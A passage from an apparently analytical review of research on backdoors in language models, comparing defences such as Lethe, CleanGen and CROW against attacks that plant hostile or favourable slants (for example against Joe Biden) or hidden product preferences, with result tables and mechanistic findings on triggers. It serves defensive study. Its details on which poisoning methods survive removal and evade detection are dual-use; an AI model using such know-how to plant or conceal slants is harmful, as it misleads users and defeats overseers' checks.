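Lethe worked well on classification. One test used the composite backdoor attack to make a Llama-2-7B model label the emotion in any triggered text as joy. Lethe cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 3.1%, while plain fine-tuning left it at 100%. Accuracy on clean text rose slightly, from 91.3% to 93.0%. Across the three models in the paper's main comparison, Lethe cut the success rate of every classification attack to below 7%. On a fourth model, GPT-J, two attacks still succeeded 8.4% and 8.9% of the time, although the paper says that every classification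 attack fell below 7%.

The next table gives success rates for models that write text, again in percent. Chen and colleagues say in the paper's 2025 preprint that CleanGen used Lethe's clean model as its reference, so the last two columns compare two uses of the same trusted model.

| Attack | Suspect model | No defence | Fine-tuning | CleanGen | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | GPT2-XL | 28.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
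| VPI | Llama-2-7B | 43.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| VPI | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.0 | 18.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Chat Backdoor | GPT2-XL | 65.0 | 22.0 | 52.0 | 9.5 |
| Chat Backdoor | Llama-2-7B | 38.0 | 18.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Chat Backdoor | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 75.0 | 55.0 | 11.0 | 16.0 |

Lethe did at least as well as CleanGen in five of the six rows, although most of the differences are small. The large difference was against Chat Backdoor in GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, where CleanGen barely helped. CleanGen did better against the same attack in DeepSeek-R1. When VPI inserted a line of code instead, both defences reduced its success rate to 4% or less in all three models tested.

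The VPI results can't show whether Lethe removes a bias backdoor, because the experiment didn't measure slant. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether each answer contained harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement to commit a crime. A calm, plausible paragraph that leans against a politician would count as harmless under those instructions, whether or not the defence had changed it. None of the other attacks in the paper aims to slant an opinion.

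Nearly all of Lethe's effect comes from the merge. Merging alone cut the emotion backdoor's success rate to 4.7% in GPT2-XL, 12.9% in Llama-2 and 1.8% in DeepSeek-R1. Adding definitions alone left it at 61.9%, 98.2% and 100% in the same models. The definitions did help in Llama-2, where both steps together cut the rate to 3.1%.

Chen and colleagues argue that the added text works because it is neutral and relevant, not just because it lengthens the prompt. When they tested this on Llama-2, three backdoors had success rates of 93.8% to 98.2% with relevant definitions and 98.2% to 100% with random words. The difference is in the direction they would expect, but neither kind of text would be much use as a defence without the merge.

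They also examined 20 prompts for which the definitions failed to stop the attack. In seven, the keywords were uninformative words such as "really". In five, the definition was for the wrong sense of the word. For example, WordNet defined "get" as a sporting term for returning a difficult shot. The other eight had suitable definitions that didn't work. Definitions would probably do even less against a bias backdoor. Defining "tax" and "plan" in a question about a politician's tax plan, for example, gives the model no reason to answer more fairly.

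### How clean does the second model have to be?

Nobody can prove that a model is free of backdoors, so *CleanGen* allows the reference model to have one, provided the same attacker hasn't compromised both models. If the two have different backdoors, a trigger for the suspect will usually not affect the reference, and a hostile word will still get a high suspicion score. If they have the same backdoor, both may give the hostile word a similar probability. For example, probabilities of 0.60 in the suspect and 0.55 in the reference give a score of about 1.1, and CleanGen would keep the word.

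The researchers tested this with three of their backdoors: inserted code, brand mentions and compliance with harmful requests. They tried all six ways of putting one backdoor in the suspect and another in the reference. The attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. These tests did not include the Biden backdoor, so they don't show what happens when either model has a planted slant.

The condition is hard to check, because a defender who doesn't know the suspect's backdoor can't confirm that the reference lacks it. Requiring a shared tokenizer also makes a shared backdoor more likely, since models with the same tokenizer often come from the same family and may descend from the same base model. If an attacker poisoned that base model, or a public dataset that several developers used for fine-tuning, both models could have the backdoor.

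Merging requires an even more closely related model, because the two sets of weights must correspond. Lethe derives its clean model from the same base model that the provider fine-tuned. This is safe when the provider is the only possible attacker, as the paper assumes, but it offers no protection if the base model was already compromised.

The defender also needs clean training data, and may not have it. Chen and colleagues therefore tried replacing the real data with 1,600 examples that GPT-5 generated from five handwritten ones. The emotion backdoor in Llama-2 then succeeded 6.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% with real data, and accuracy fell from 92.9% to 86.2%. In another test, they assumed the attacker knew about the merge and had prepared for it. The preprint reports that across five models, the attack then succeeded between 8.6% and 15.3% of the time after Lethe. The defence still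 helped a great deal, but was less thorough than against an attacker who hadn't expected it.

A reference model without a backdoor can still have ordinary biases. CleanGen takes its replacement words from the reference, so it pulls the suspect's answers towards what the reference would have written. If the reference is fair on the topic, this is what the defender wants. If the reference leans the same way as the planted slant, the slanted words will have lower suspicion scores and more of them will get through. If it leans the other way, some replacements may introduce a new slant. CleanGen does not restore the suspect's original opinion in any of these cases.

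### Why keep the suspect model?

A defender whose reference model is as good as the suspect model should use the reference instead. CleanGen makes sense when the suspect model is more capable than the reference, which is how the paper describes them.

The tests don't quite match that description. *CleanGen* compares reference models of different sizes, and the scores for the one with 13 billion parameters are identical to those under the standard settings. The standard reference was therefore probably that model, which is larger than any of the suspects, at about 7 billion parameters each. With a reference built from Llama-2-13B, the model with the Biden backdoor scored 5.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.08 on its own. Someone who had that reference would have had little reason to keep the suspect.

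Smaller references also stopped most attacks, and using them is closer to the situation CleanGen is meant for. With a reference built from the original Llama-7B, the attack success rate was only 2% for the Biden backdoor and 5% for Chat Backdoor in Vicuna-7B. Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell slightly, from 6.31 to 6.07.

The loss could be larger if the suspect were far more capable. A high suspicion score means that the suspect gives a token a much higher probability than the reference does, which may be due to a backdoor or just to the suspect being more accurate. If the suspect gives the correct name of a newly elected minister a probability of 0.80 and an older reference gives it 0.01, the score is 80, and CleanGen replaces a correct answer with a worse one. The defence is therefore most likely to interfere where the suspect most improves on the reference. The tests used 7-billion-parameter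 models with references of similar or greater size, so they can't show how serious this would be for a much stronger suspect.

The suspect may also have a special skill that the reference lacks. Lethe addresses this case, in which the provider has trained the suspect on the user's whole dataset and the user can train on only a tenth of it. Discarding the suspect would waste the work the user paid for, but to justify keeping it, the merged model has to do better than the small clean model, not merely match the suspect.

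Merging is a fairly safe precaution for a user who has no evidence of a backdoor, at least on a task as narrow as emotion classification. When Chen and colleagues applied Lethe to two clean emotion classifiers, the accuracy of one rose from 92.4% to 92.7% and that of the other fell from 91.6% to 91.0%.

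## Do bias backdoors survive removal?

Most of the tests described so far counted insults, refusals, wrong labels or inserted code, and few measured slanted opinion. Das and colleagues measured slant in all their tests, and they tried CROW and CleanGen on the same five backdoor attacks. CROW, which retrains the suspect model, weakened four of the attacks but left the fifth, virtual prompt injection (VPI), about as hostile as before. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words with those of a reference model, brought the scores for all five close to that of a model with no backdoor.

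### The experiment

For their main experiments, Das and colleagues planted five kinds of backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The composite backdoor attack (CBA) and EmbedX respond to trigger words, while VPI, SFT and DPO respond to the topic itself. The topics were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI, and the questions came from the datasets that Yan and colleagues published with VPI.

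For each attack and topic, they trained hostile and favourable versions at poisoning ratios of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%. They also trained each version in two ways. In the plain variant, the model learns to give only the slanted answer. In the concatenated variant, it learns to give a normal answer with the slanted one attached. This makes 240 combinations, and they scored each one before any defence, after CROW and after CleanGen. (For CBA and EmbedX, each score is an average over twelve trigger words.)

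The attacks differ in their training answers as well as their triggers. GPT-4 wrote the answers for VPI, whereas Llama 2 itself wrote those for the other four attacks. Das and colleagues kept this difference to match the original version of VPI. VPI and SFT therefore use the same kind of trigger but different training text.

The judge model, GPT-5-nano, scored answers from 0, for text that is supportive or has no negativity, to 10, for text that is hostile, derogatory or harmful. Its instructions don't name the topic, so it rates the tone of the whole answer rather than the answer's attitude to Biden or OpenAI. A fair answer about abortion could score above zero if it described deaths from unsafe operations, and so could an answer that defended Biden by attacking his critics. The clean model answered the same questions and scored 0.13 on each topic, which partly addresses this concern. Das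 and colleagues recommend checking the scores against human ratings, since model judges can give higher scores to longer answers or text like their own.

### Hostile slants

The table gives the mean negativity scores for the hostile backdoors over the three topics and four poisoning ratios. The clean model scores 0.13.

| Attack | Variant | No defence | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
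| CBA | Plain | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| CBA | Concatenated | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| EmbedX | Plain | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| EmbedX | Concatenated | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| VPI | Plain | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| VPI | Concatenated | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| SFT | Plain | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| SFT | Concatenated | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| DPO | Plain | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| DPO | Concatenated | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

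(These are the paper's own means. A few differ by 0.01 from the average of its individual results.)

CleanGen worked on every attack. Across the 120 hostile combinations, the highest score after CleanGen was 0.19, for a CBA backdoor against Biden that had scored 0.33 without a defence. For VPI, the scores after CleanGen ranged from 0.11 to 0.15.

However, the test conditions strongly favoured CleanGen. Its reference model was Llama 2 as it was before the attacker fine-tuned it, and that model's score is also the baseline. Every replacement word therefore came from the model that the defence was supposed to restore. The result is still consistent with CleanGen's original test on hostile answers about Biden, which used a different reference model.

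CROW's results vary much more. It removed the SFT backdoors completely, as far as the scores can measure, and most of the slant from CBA and DPO. The EmbedX backdoors were weak to begin with, only about 0.09 above the baseline, and kept roughly two-thirds of that excess. VPI, the strongest attack on average, lost nothing in the plain variant and little in the concatenated one.

SFT barely worked at ratios of 50% and below, where it scored between 0.11 and 0.17, but it was one of the strongest attacks at 100%. The averages therefore make it look like a weak attack that would have been easy to remove. To avoid this, the next table compares the plain variants at a ratio of 100%, before and after CROW.

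| Attack | Abortion | Joe Biden | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 0.28 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.37 → 0.12 |
| EmbedX | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.23 → 0.20 |
| VPI | 0.24 → 0.32 | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.49 → 0.58 |
| SFT | 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.44 → 0.13 | 0.58 → 0.10 |
| DPO | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.43 → 0.19 | 0.36 → 0.19 |

Before the defence, SFT and VPI had identical scores on abortion and Biden, and SFT was more hostile on OpenAI. CROW then removed the SFT slant on all three topics but left the VPI slant slightly worse, so initial hostility alone does not explain why VPI survived. A topic trigger does not guarantee survival either, since SFT and DPO also have them.

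Das and colleagues report a correlation of 0.71 between a hostile backdoor's scores before and after a defence, and suggest that stronger backdoors may be more deeply embedded in the model. VPI probably accounts for much of the correlation, because it scored high both before and after CROW. However, the SFT results at 100% show that a strong slant can disappear entirely.

DPO produced the highest score of any undefended model, 0.61 for the plain variant on Biden at a ratio of 5%, and CROW reduced it to 0.20. The size of this drop overstates CROW's benefit because the attack had already damaged the model so badly that it scored 0.21 on MMLU, worse than random guessing. A user who checked the model's general ability would have rejected it before trying any defence.

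### VPI after retraining

VPI's response to CROW depended on the poisoning ratio. The table shows the concatenated variant before and after CROW.

| Poisoning ratio | Abortion | Joe Biden | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.52 → 0.15 | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.53 → 0.44 |
| 33% | 0.47 → 0.17 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.49 → 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.46 → 0.19 | 0.49 → 0.62 | 0.48 → 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.51 → 0.32 | 0.45 → 0.67 | 0.48 → 0.62 |

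On Biden and OpenAI, CROW lowered the score a little at the lowest ratio and raised it at the others. The largest increase was on Biden at 100%, from 0.45 to 0.67. On abortion, CROW removed nearly all of the slant at 5% and half of it even at 100%. But in the plain variant, the abortion slant was weaker to begin with, and CROW increased it at every ratio except 5%.

Across both variants, 14 of the 24 hostile VPI scores rose after CROW, nine fell and one stayed the same. The average fell from 0.47 to 0.34 at a poisoning ratio of 5%, but rose from 0.44 to 0.50 at 100%. Before CROW, VPI was no more hostile at higher ratios, so testing only the undefended models would not have shown that the heavily poisoned ones would be harder to repair.

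Das and colleagues describe the poisoning ratio's effect on resistance as minimal, which is fair as an average over all the attacks but not for VPI. Their overall conclusion that both kinds of trigger have low resistance to removal has the same problem, since they also describe CROW as "fairly ineffective" against hostile VPI.

The only evidence that the defences work similarly on a larger model comes from Llama-2-13B-chat, on which Das and colleagues repeated CBA and SFT. The clean 13B model scores 0.12 on average. CROW reduced the average score of the hostile CBA backdoors from 0.22 to 0.14 in the plain variant and from 0.18 to 0.13 in the concatenated one. It reduced the SFT average from 0.21 to 0.12 in both variants. At a ratio of 100%, where SFT was strongest, CROW reduced the plain variant's score from 0.31 to 0.16 on abortion, from 0.44 to 0.10 on Biden and from 0.56 to 0.11 on OpenAI.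 After CleanGen, the averages for the two attacks were 0.13 and 0.14.

These results confirm that CROW can remove a strong SFT slant, but they don't include VPI, the one attack that clearly survived CROW. VPI's survival has therefore been shown in only one model, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. Das and colleagues expect a model's architecture and size to make little difference to how poisoning works, but they present this as a hypothesis for others to test on larger and newer designs.

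### Favourable slants

The favourable backdoors were much less successful. A lower score means a more favourable answer, or at least a less negative one.

| Attack | Variant | No defence | After CROW | After CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Plain | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| CBA | Concatenated | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| EmbedX | Plain | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| EmbedX | Concatenated | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
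| VPI | Plain | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| VPI | Concatenated | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| SFT | Plain | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| SFT | Concatenated | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| DPO | Plain | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| DPO | Concatenated | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The best individual score was 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the clean model. DPO made the model slightly more negative, although it was meant to do the opposite. Das and colleagues suggest that trigger words may work better than topic triggers for favourable slants, but the scores differ by only a few hundredths and were published without error margins. These differences are too small to rank the attacks or to show whether a defence removed anything.

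Yan and colleagues had also found favourable slants harder to plant, and thought the reason was that their clean models were already positive about the topics. Das and colleagues agree but add a second explanation, which is that the training itself is harder. They gave the clean Llama 2 the favourable and hostile training answers and measured its perplexity on each, where a higher value means that the model finds the text less likely. They also calculated a margin for each pair of answers to the same question:

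M = log Pr(hostile answer | question) − log Pr(favourable answer | question)

A positive margin means that the clean model gives the hostile answer a higher probability.

| Topic | Perplexity, favourable | Perplexity, hostile | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 6.07 | 5.59 | 9.77 |
| Joe Biden | 7.24 | 5.39 | 18.89 |
| OpenAI | 7.53 | 6.03 | 21.52 |

The hostile answers were more likely on all three topics. Das and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on a small dataset is unlikely to reverse a preference the model learned from a huge one, unless the attacker trains the model so heavily that its general ability suffers. With the same amount of training, the hostile version should therefore end up stronger.

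One pattern in their results fits this account. The margin is smallest for abortion and largest for OpenAI, and the hostile SFT scores at 100% follow the same order (0.24, 0.44 and 0.58). But three topics is a very small sample, and the insult backdoors of Min and colleagues show that a model can learn text it initially gives a low probability. Perplexity also depends on style, not just opinion. Llama 2 may give gushing praise a low probability because of its tone, and could still give a calm favourable answer a fairly high one.

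A simpler explanation is that the judge's scale only measures negativity, so a neutral answer and a flattering one can both score 0. If training turned a balanced answer about OpenAI into an advertisement for the company, the score might not change. Yan and colleagues had their judge classify answers as positive, neutral or negative, which at least separates balance from praise. The scores of Das and colleagues show that favourable training removed little negativity from the answers, but they don't measure how much praise it added.

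### Over-correction

After CROW, some of the models with favourable backdoors became more negative than the clean model. With the plain DPO variant, the score on abortion rose from 0.15 to 0.36 at a ratio of 33%, and the score on Biden rose from 0.13 to 0.25 at 5%. Models with CBA's favourable backdoors also passed the baseline, but by less. Das and colleagues call this over-correction and suggest that the favourable slants were so weak that removing them pushed the model too far the other way, in effect planting a hostile bias.

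CROW probably does not correct the slant in this sense. It trains the model for smoother processing and good performance on ordinary text, and that training does not measure whether an answer is favourable or hostile. CROW could instead be making some models more negative as a side effect, whatever backdoor they have. Applying CROW to the clean Llama 2 and scoring its answers on the three topics would help settle this, but Das and colleagues do not report doing so.

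Their other results provide a partial substitute. Any side effect of CROW itself should appear in hostile and favourable models alike, and the CBA models show this pattern on abortion. After CROW, the average score was 0.19 both for the models the attacker had trained to be hostile and for those trained to be favourable. A leftover slant would have made the hostile group more negative than the favourable group, and an over-corrected one would have done the reverse. The scores suggest that CROW removed the planted difference and that something else made both groups more negative.

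The same comparison helps with the other attacks, because subtracting the favourable score from the hostile one cancels out any shift common to both. The gap for the plain variant of VPI was 0.26 before any defence and 0.28 after CROW, so the remaining hostile scores can't be due to a general drift towards negativity. EmbedX's gap fell from 0.10 to 0.06, so some of its slant survived. For SFT, CBA and DPO, the gap was close to zero or slightly negative after CROW. CleanGen left no gap larger than 0.02 for any attack.

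DPO's large increases are harder to explain. In the plain variant, the models trained to be favourable ended up more negative (0.19) than the ones trained to be hostile (0.16). This could be over-correction, but most of the difference comes from a few extreme scores, and CROW had also damaged these models' general ability. Whatever the cause, someone who applies CROW to a model with a favourable slant, or with a slant too weak to notice, may end up with a more hostile model.

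### CROW's own test on a topic trigger

Min and colleagues had already tested CROW on a version of VPI with a real topic trigger, separately from their main experiments with fixed phrases and insults. They poisoned 1% of the training data to make a model respond negatively to prompts that mentioned Joe Biden, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers. The attack success rate was 38.09% without a defence and 0.58% after CROW. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 3.52 to 3.97.

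They also tested an attack that puts the trigger condition, again the mention of a particular person or thing, in the model's instructions. CROW reduced its success rate from 89.10% to 3.52%. The two experiments used Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Min and colleagues don't specify which attack used which dataset, so the second result may concern wrong labels rather than biased answers, which would make it less relevant to slanted opinions. They also don't name the model they used for these tests.

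The VPI result conflicts with that of Das and colleagues. Both groups used CROW against VPI, with Biden as the topic and a hostile slant, but the slant almost disappeared in one study and mostly stayed in the other. In the study where it stayed, the setup closest to the other study's was the plain variant at a poisoning ratio of 5%, and the negativity score on Biden fell only from 0.45 to 0.40.

The difference in how the two studies measured slant doesn't explain why their results conflict. If CROW had reduced the share of hostile answers from more than a third to less than 1%, the average negativity should also have fallen close to the clean model's level. But in Das and colleagues' experiments, the lowest score for hostile VPI on Biden after CROW was 0.39, three times the clean model's score.

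### Slants that survive ordinary training

CROW and CleanGen are defences against backdoors, but most models also go through further training for other reasons. For example, a developer who doesn't suspect poisoning may train a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to be a chatbot. A bias planted in the base model reaches the chatbot's users only if it survives this training.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by training models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch. Each model learned from 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. One attack, which they call belief manipulation, taught the models to prefer one item to another whenever a user compared the two. Half of the 100 pairs were rival products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other half concerned facts the attacker wanted the models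 to get wrong, such as whether Texas or California is larger.

They then trained the models on clean data to be helpful and harmless, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by direct preference optimisation. The poisoned models still favoured the attacker's choice more often than clean models did, for both products and facts, on questions that were not in the poisoned data. Even after this training, the largest model answered that Texas is smaller than California and gave invented areas for both states to support the claim.

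Zhang and colleagues don't class belief manipulation as a backdoor, because it has no trigger phrase and affects anyone who asks about the comparison. Under Das and colleagues' definitions, however, the comparison itself is a semantic trigger, and a planted preference for one printer company is very close to a bias backdoor. A negativity score would miss this preference because it is favourable. The test could detect it because it compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, one for each product.

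The evidence has limits. An attack counted as successful if the model gave the biased sentence a higher probability than the alternative, even if it never wrote a biased answer. Zhang and colleagues also call an attack persistent if it still has any measurable effect, even a weakened one. The later training was not designed to remove a slant. Conversations collected to make a model helpful and harmless probably contain few comparisons of printers, so little in them would have contradicted what the model had learned.

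One of their other attacks, which used a trigger phrase to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive. After the same training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. This may be because safety training directly counters the planted behaviour by teaching the model to refuse many harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that their models, which were trained on only about 5% of the data used for the full versions, may have been too limited to learn such a complex behaviour in the first place.

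A bias can also pass from one model to another. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, studied distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". They poisoned only the teacher, with six kinds of bias, including hidden advertisements and slanted narratives. In one example, the student summarises a bad product review accurately and then recommends a particular shop. The attack uses no trigger word, but in the version closest to a topic trigger, the bias appears only in one kind of task, such as summarising reviews.

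With 25 poisoned examples, 0.25% of the teacher's training data, the teacher gave biased answers on the chosen task 69.4% of the time and the student 76.9% of the time. In another version, the attacker wanted the bias to spread to as many tasks as possible. On tasks not used in distillation, the bias appeared about 6 to 29 times as often in the student as in the teacher.

Distillation is a weaker test of persistence than training on clean data, because the student learns the bias directly from the teacher's answers. The increase in bias from teacher to student is more surprising. Chaudhari and colleagues also found that perplexity filters, bias detectors and language models used as judges were not enough to catch the biased text. A defender who trains a fresh model on a suspect model's answers, hoping to keep its skills but remove the backdoor, could therefore end up with a more biased model.

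## Why does one bias backdoor survive when others are removed?

In tests by Das and colleagues, SFT and virtual prompt injection (VPI) could make a model equally hostile to Joe Biden, but CROW removed the slant only when SFT had produced it. Nobody has established why. Das and colleagues suggest some possible reasons, and others come from studies of how backdoors work inside a model. The published scores are detailed enough for at least a rough test of most of these ideas.

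### Topic triggers

Das and colleagues expected semantic triggers to be harder to remove than syntactic ones. They reasoned that a model attends strongly to a trigger word, so the backdoor should sit mostly in the weights that process that word. A topic trigger's signal comes from the whole prompt, so the changes should spread more widely through the model and be harder to undo.

The results don't support this. The table shows how far above the clean model's 0.13 each attack's hostile backdoors scored, before and after CROW. Each figure is an average calculated from 24 published scores.

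| Attack | Trigger | Who wrote the slanted answers | Excess before CROW | Excess after CROW | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | Topic | GPT-4 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 95% |
| EmbedX | Word | Llama 2 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 65% |
| CBA | Words | Llama 2 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 26% |
| DPO | Topic | Llama 2 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 22% |
| SFT | Topic | Llama 2 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0% |

The type of trigger is a poor guide to whether CROW will work. CROW completely removed one attack with a topic trigger but barely affected another. EmbedX, which has a word trigger, kept most of its slant.

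It is also doubtful that a model stores a word trigger in one place. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied the French backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter version of Gaperon, which three Latin words activate. The researchers ran the model with the trigger intact and saved its internal activity. They then replaced the trigger with random noise, put back one piece of the saved activity at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French returned:

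Recovery = 100% × (LD_restored − LD_noise) / (LD_trigger − LD_noise)

LD is the model's average score for a set of French words minus its average score for a set of English ones. In the early layers, where the model recognises the trigger, no single attention head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten most important heads together accounted for 20% to 25%. This is only one backdoor, and its makers planted it in pretraining rather than fine-tuning, but it shows that a model can spread the recognition of even a fixed phrase across many components.

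Models also don't always learn the exact trigger. The Latin backdoor worked 98.9% of the time with the words in the right order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders. Only completely reversing the words weakened it substantially, to 69.8%. Hughes, Xing and colleagues found even looser triggers in a benchmark of backdoored models. They tested 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers on models with single-word triggers and semantic triggers related to Biden. In the models trained to comply with harmful requests, many tokens that nobody had planted also worked. In one Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked only near the middle of the list.

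A topic trigger has to generalise because users phrase questions about the same topic in different ways. Word triggers can evidently generalise too, in ways the attacker may not intend. The two types differ less inside the model than their definitions would lead one to expect, which is another reason to doubt that trigger type determines whether a backdoor survives.

### Initial strength

Das and colleagues also suggest that stronger backdoors are more deeply embedded. For hostile backdoors with topic triggers, they report a correlation of 0.70 between a backdoor's effectiveness before a defence and its resistance to that defence. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would mean none.

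VPI accounts for most of this relationship. For CROW alone, the correlation between the individual VPI, SFT and DPO models' scores before and after the defence is 0.59, but it falls to 0.05 when VPI is excluded. For SFT alone, the correlation is −0.41, because the SFT models that were most hostile before CROW were among the least hostile afterwards.

The backdoor's initial strength doesn't explain the differences between VPI models either. On abortion, at poisoning ratios of 33% and 50%, the models trained on concatenated answers were more than twice as hostile as the plain ones before CROW, but less hostile than the plain ones after it. At 50%, the concatenated model's hostility fell from 0.46 to 0.19, while the plain model's rose from 0.21 to 0.30.

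A backdoor could still be deeply embedded in a way the negativity score doesn't capture. Training might change the weights a lot without making the answers much more hostile, or make the answers very hostile with only a small change to the weights. Comparing the weights before and after each attack would test this more directly than comparing scores, but Das and colleagues don't report doing this.

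### GPT-4's answers

Das and colleagues suggest that VPI was so effective because GPT-4, a more capable model than Llama 2, wrote its training answers. This might also explain why VPI survived CROW.

Llama 2's own hostile answers may already have been close to what it would write if asked. A small adjustment could then make it produce them by default, and a little further training could reverse that adjustment. GPT-4's answers would differ more in vocabulary, structure and content, so Llama 2 would have to change more to learn them, and that change might take more training to reverse.

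This is speculative, and one result doesn't fit it well. Before any defence, the VPI models scored 0.46 on MMLU, the same as the clean model, while the hostile SFT models averaged 0.43. If VPI changed the model more than SFT did, it still did less damage to the model's general knowledge. Das and colleagues think better training data may have helped the model combine the new behaviour with what it already knew. That could also make the backdoor harder to remove without affecting anything else, but they haven't tested this.

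Who wrote the training answers can't fully explain which backdoors survive. GPT-4 also wrote the answers about abortion, yet CROW removed nearly all of the concatenated VPI slant on that topic at a poisoning ratio of 5%. EmbedX kept much of its slant even though Llama 2 wrote its training answers. If GPT-4's text does make a backdoor more durable, the effect must depend on the topic and the amount of poisoned data, and other factors can make a backdoor durable too.

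VPI and SFT also differ in their training settings. Das and colleagues ran VPI with its original authors' code and settings, but chose the settings for SFT themselves. Settings such as the number of training steps and the size of each update can affect how much a model learns and how easily it forgets. The published comparison can't show whether VPI survived because of GPT-4's text, those settings, or both.

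### Fluent slants and smooth layers

CROW assumes that a trigger causes abrupt changes from layer to layer, but the original evidence came from backdoors very unlike VPI. Min and colleagues compared a clean model with one backdoored to respond with an insult or a refusal when the prompt contained the made-up word "BadMagic". The clean model changed smoothly from layer to layer even when the prompt contained this trigger, so the odd word alone didn't cause the jumps. However, the largest difference appeared between the embeddings and the first layer, as the model began to process that word.

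A question about Biden contains no such word, and a clean model can write fluent criticism of a politician. A bias backdoor might use the same internal processes as ordinary criticism and cause no unusual jumps, which would leave little for CROW to smooth out.

There is some evidence that backdoors can work this way. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied the French and German backdoors in three sizes of Gaperon. They compared each real trigger with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length to find the ten attention heads that mattered most to the backdoor. They then found the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was naturally in French or German. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

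J = heads in both lists / different heads in either list

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. By chance, the index would be below 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over parts of the model that already control the output language. A defence that looks for unusual internal activity could therefore miss them.

The later study of the French backdoor found another way for a trigger to escape detection. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity whether it was processing French or English. Between layers 17 and 26, the classifiers labelled triggered prompts as English, even though the model was about to write in French. Corrupting the activity at the prompt's last token in any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal was still present. The researchers suggest that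 it travels in a form unrelated to the model's normal representation of French, but they acknowledge that the French direction is poorly defined in most of those layers, which makes this interpretation uncertain.

Neither study measured the smoothness that CROW relies on, and both concern backdoors in which odd phrases switch the output language. A bias backdoor might similarly reuse the model's ordinary ability to criticise people, but Lasnier and colleagues do not determine whether harmful backdoors work this way.

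SFT backdoors are the main problem for this explanation. They also produce fluent, slanted answers about a topic, yet CROW removed them. They may have caused jumps between layers after all, or CROW may have removed them for another reason. CROW also trains the model on ordinary text, at a learning rate ten times higher than the one Das and colleagues used to plant the SFT backdoors, so ordinary forgetting might have been enough. Das and colleagues didn't test plain fine-tuning, so their results don't show what the smoothing added.

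The same uncertainty affects Min and colleagues' successful test of CROW against VPI. They say the result confirms that topic triggers disturb the hidden states in a detectable way, but their evidence is the fall in the attack success rate (ASR) after training, which forgetting could also cause. They would need to measure the jumps in the hidden states before training to show that the trigger caused any.

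Their poisoning ratio of 1% did fit CROW's other assumption, that a backdoor comes from overfitting to a few poisoned examples. Das and colleagues used ratios of at least 5%, which may partly explain why the two studies disagree about VPI. But the difference in ratios doesn't explain why CROW removed the SFT backdoors, which were strongest at a ratio of 100%.

### How a reworded backdoor can look cured

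Whether a backdoor appears to survive also depends on how researchers count successes. If they search for a fixed sentence in the model's output, a defence that slightly changes the wording can make the backdoor appear to be gone.

An independent replication of a removal method shows how much a drop in attack success rate (ASR) can overstate the removal of a backdoor. The backdoor made Llama-2-7B-Chat answer triggered questions with "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." The method identifies the attention heads most involved in the backdoor, combines their average activity into a vector, and subtracts that vector from one of the model's layers. At layer 20, this cut the ASR by about 95%, but 69.5% of the answers were still refusals that began with "Sorry" instead of "I am sorry".

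The replication also used a judge model to sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. By this measure, subtracting the vector worked best at layer 11, where 30.47% of the answers were good, compared with 65.63% without the trigger. The method therefore restored only 46% of the normal rate (30.47 / 65.63), and far less at layer 20. Some of the shortfall may come from damage done by the method rather than from what remains of the backdoor, since wrong and strange answers also count as failures, but the model is still broken for the user either way.

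Another method in the replication was to switch off the 32 attention heads most involved in the backdoor. Afterwards, about 99% of the answers were still refusals, counting reworded ones. The exact refusal appeared in 65% of answers, so counting it alone would suggest a modest improvement.

A judge model can measure slant without relying on exact wording, but it still needs a threshold for what counts as slanted. A defence that turns scathing answers into mildly critical ones will seem to have failed if any negative answer counts as a success for the attacker, and to have worked completely if only openly hostile answers count.

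None of this explains why VPI survived and SFT didn't, because Das and colleagues used the same negativity score for both. That score also has problems.

### Tone and stance

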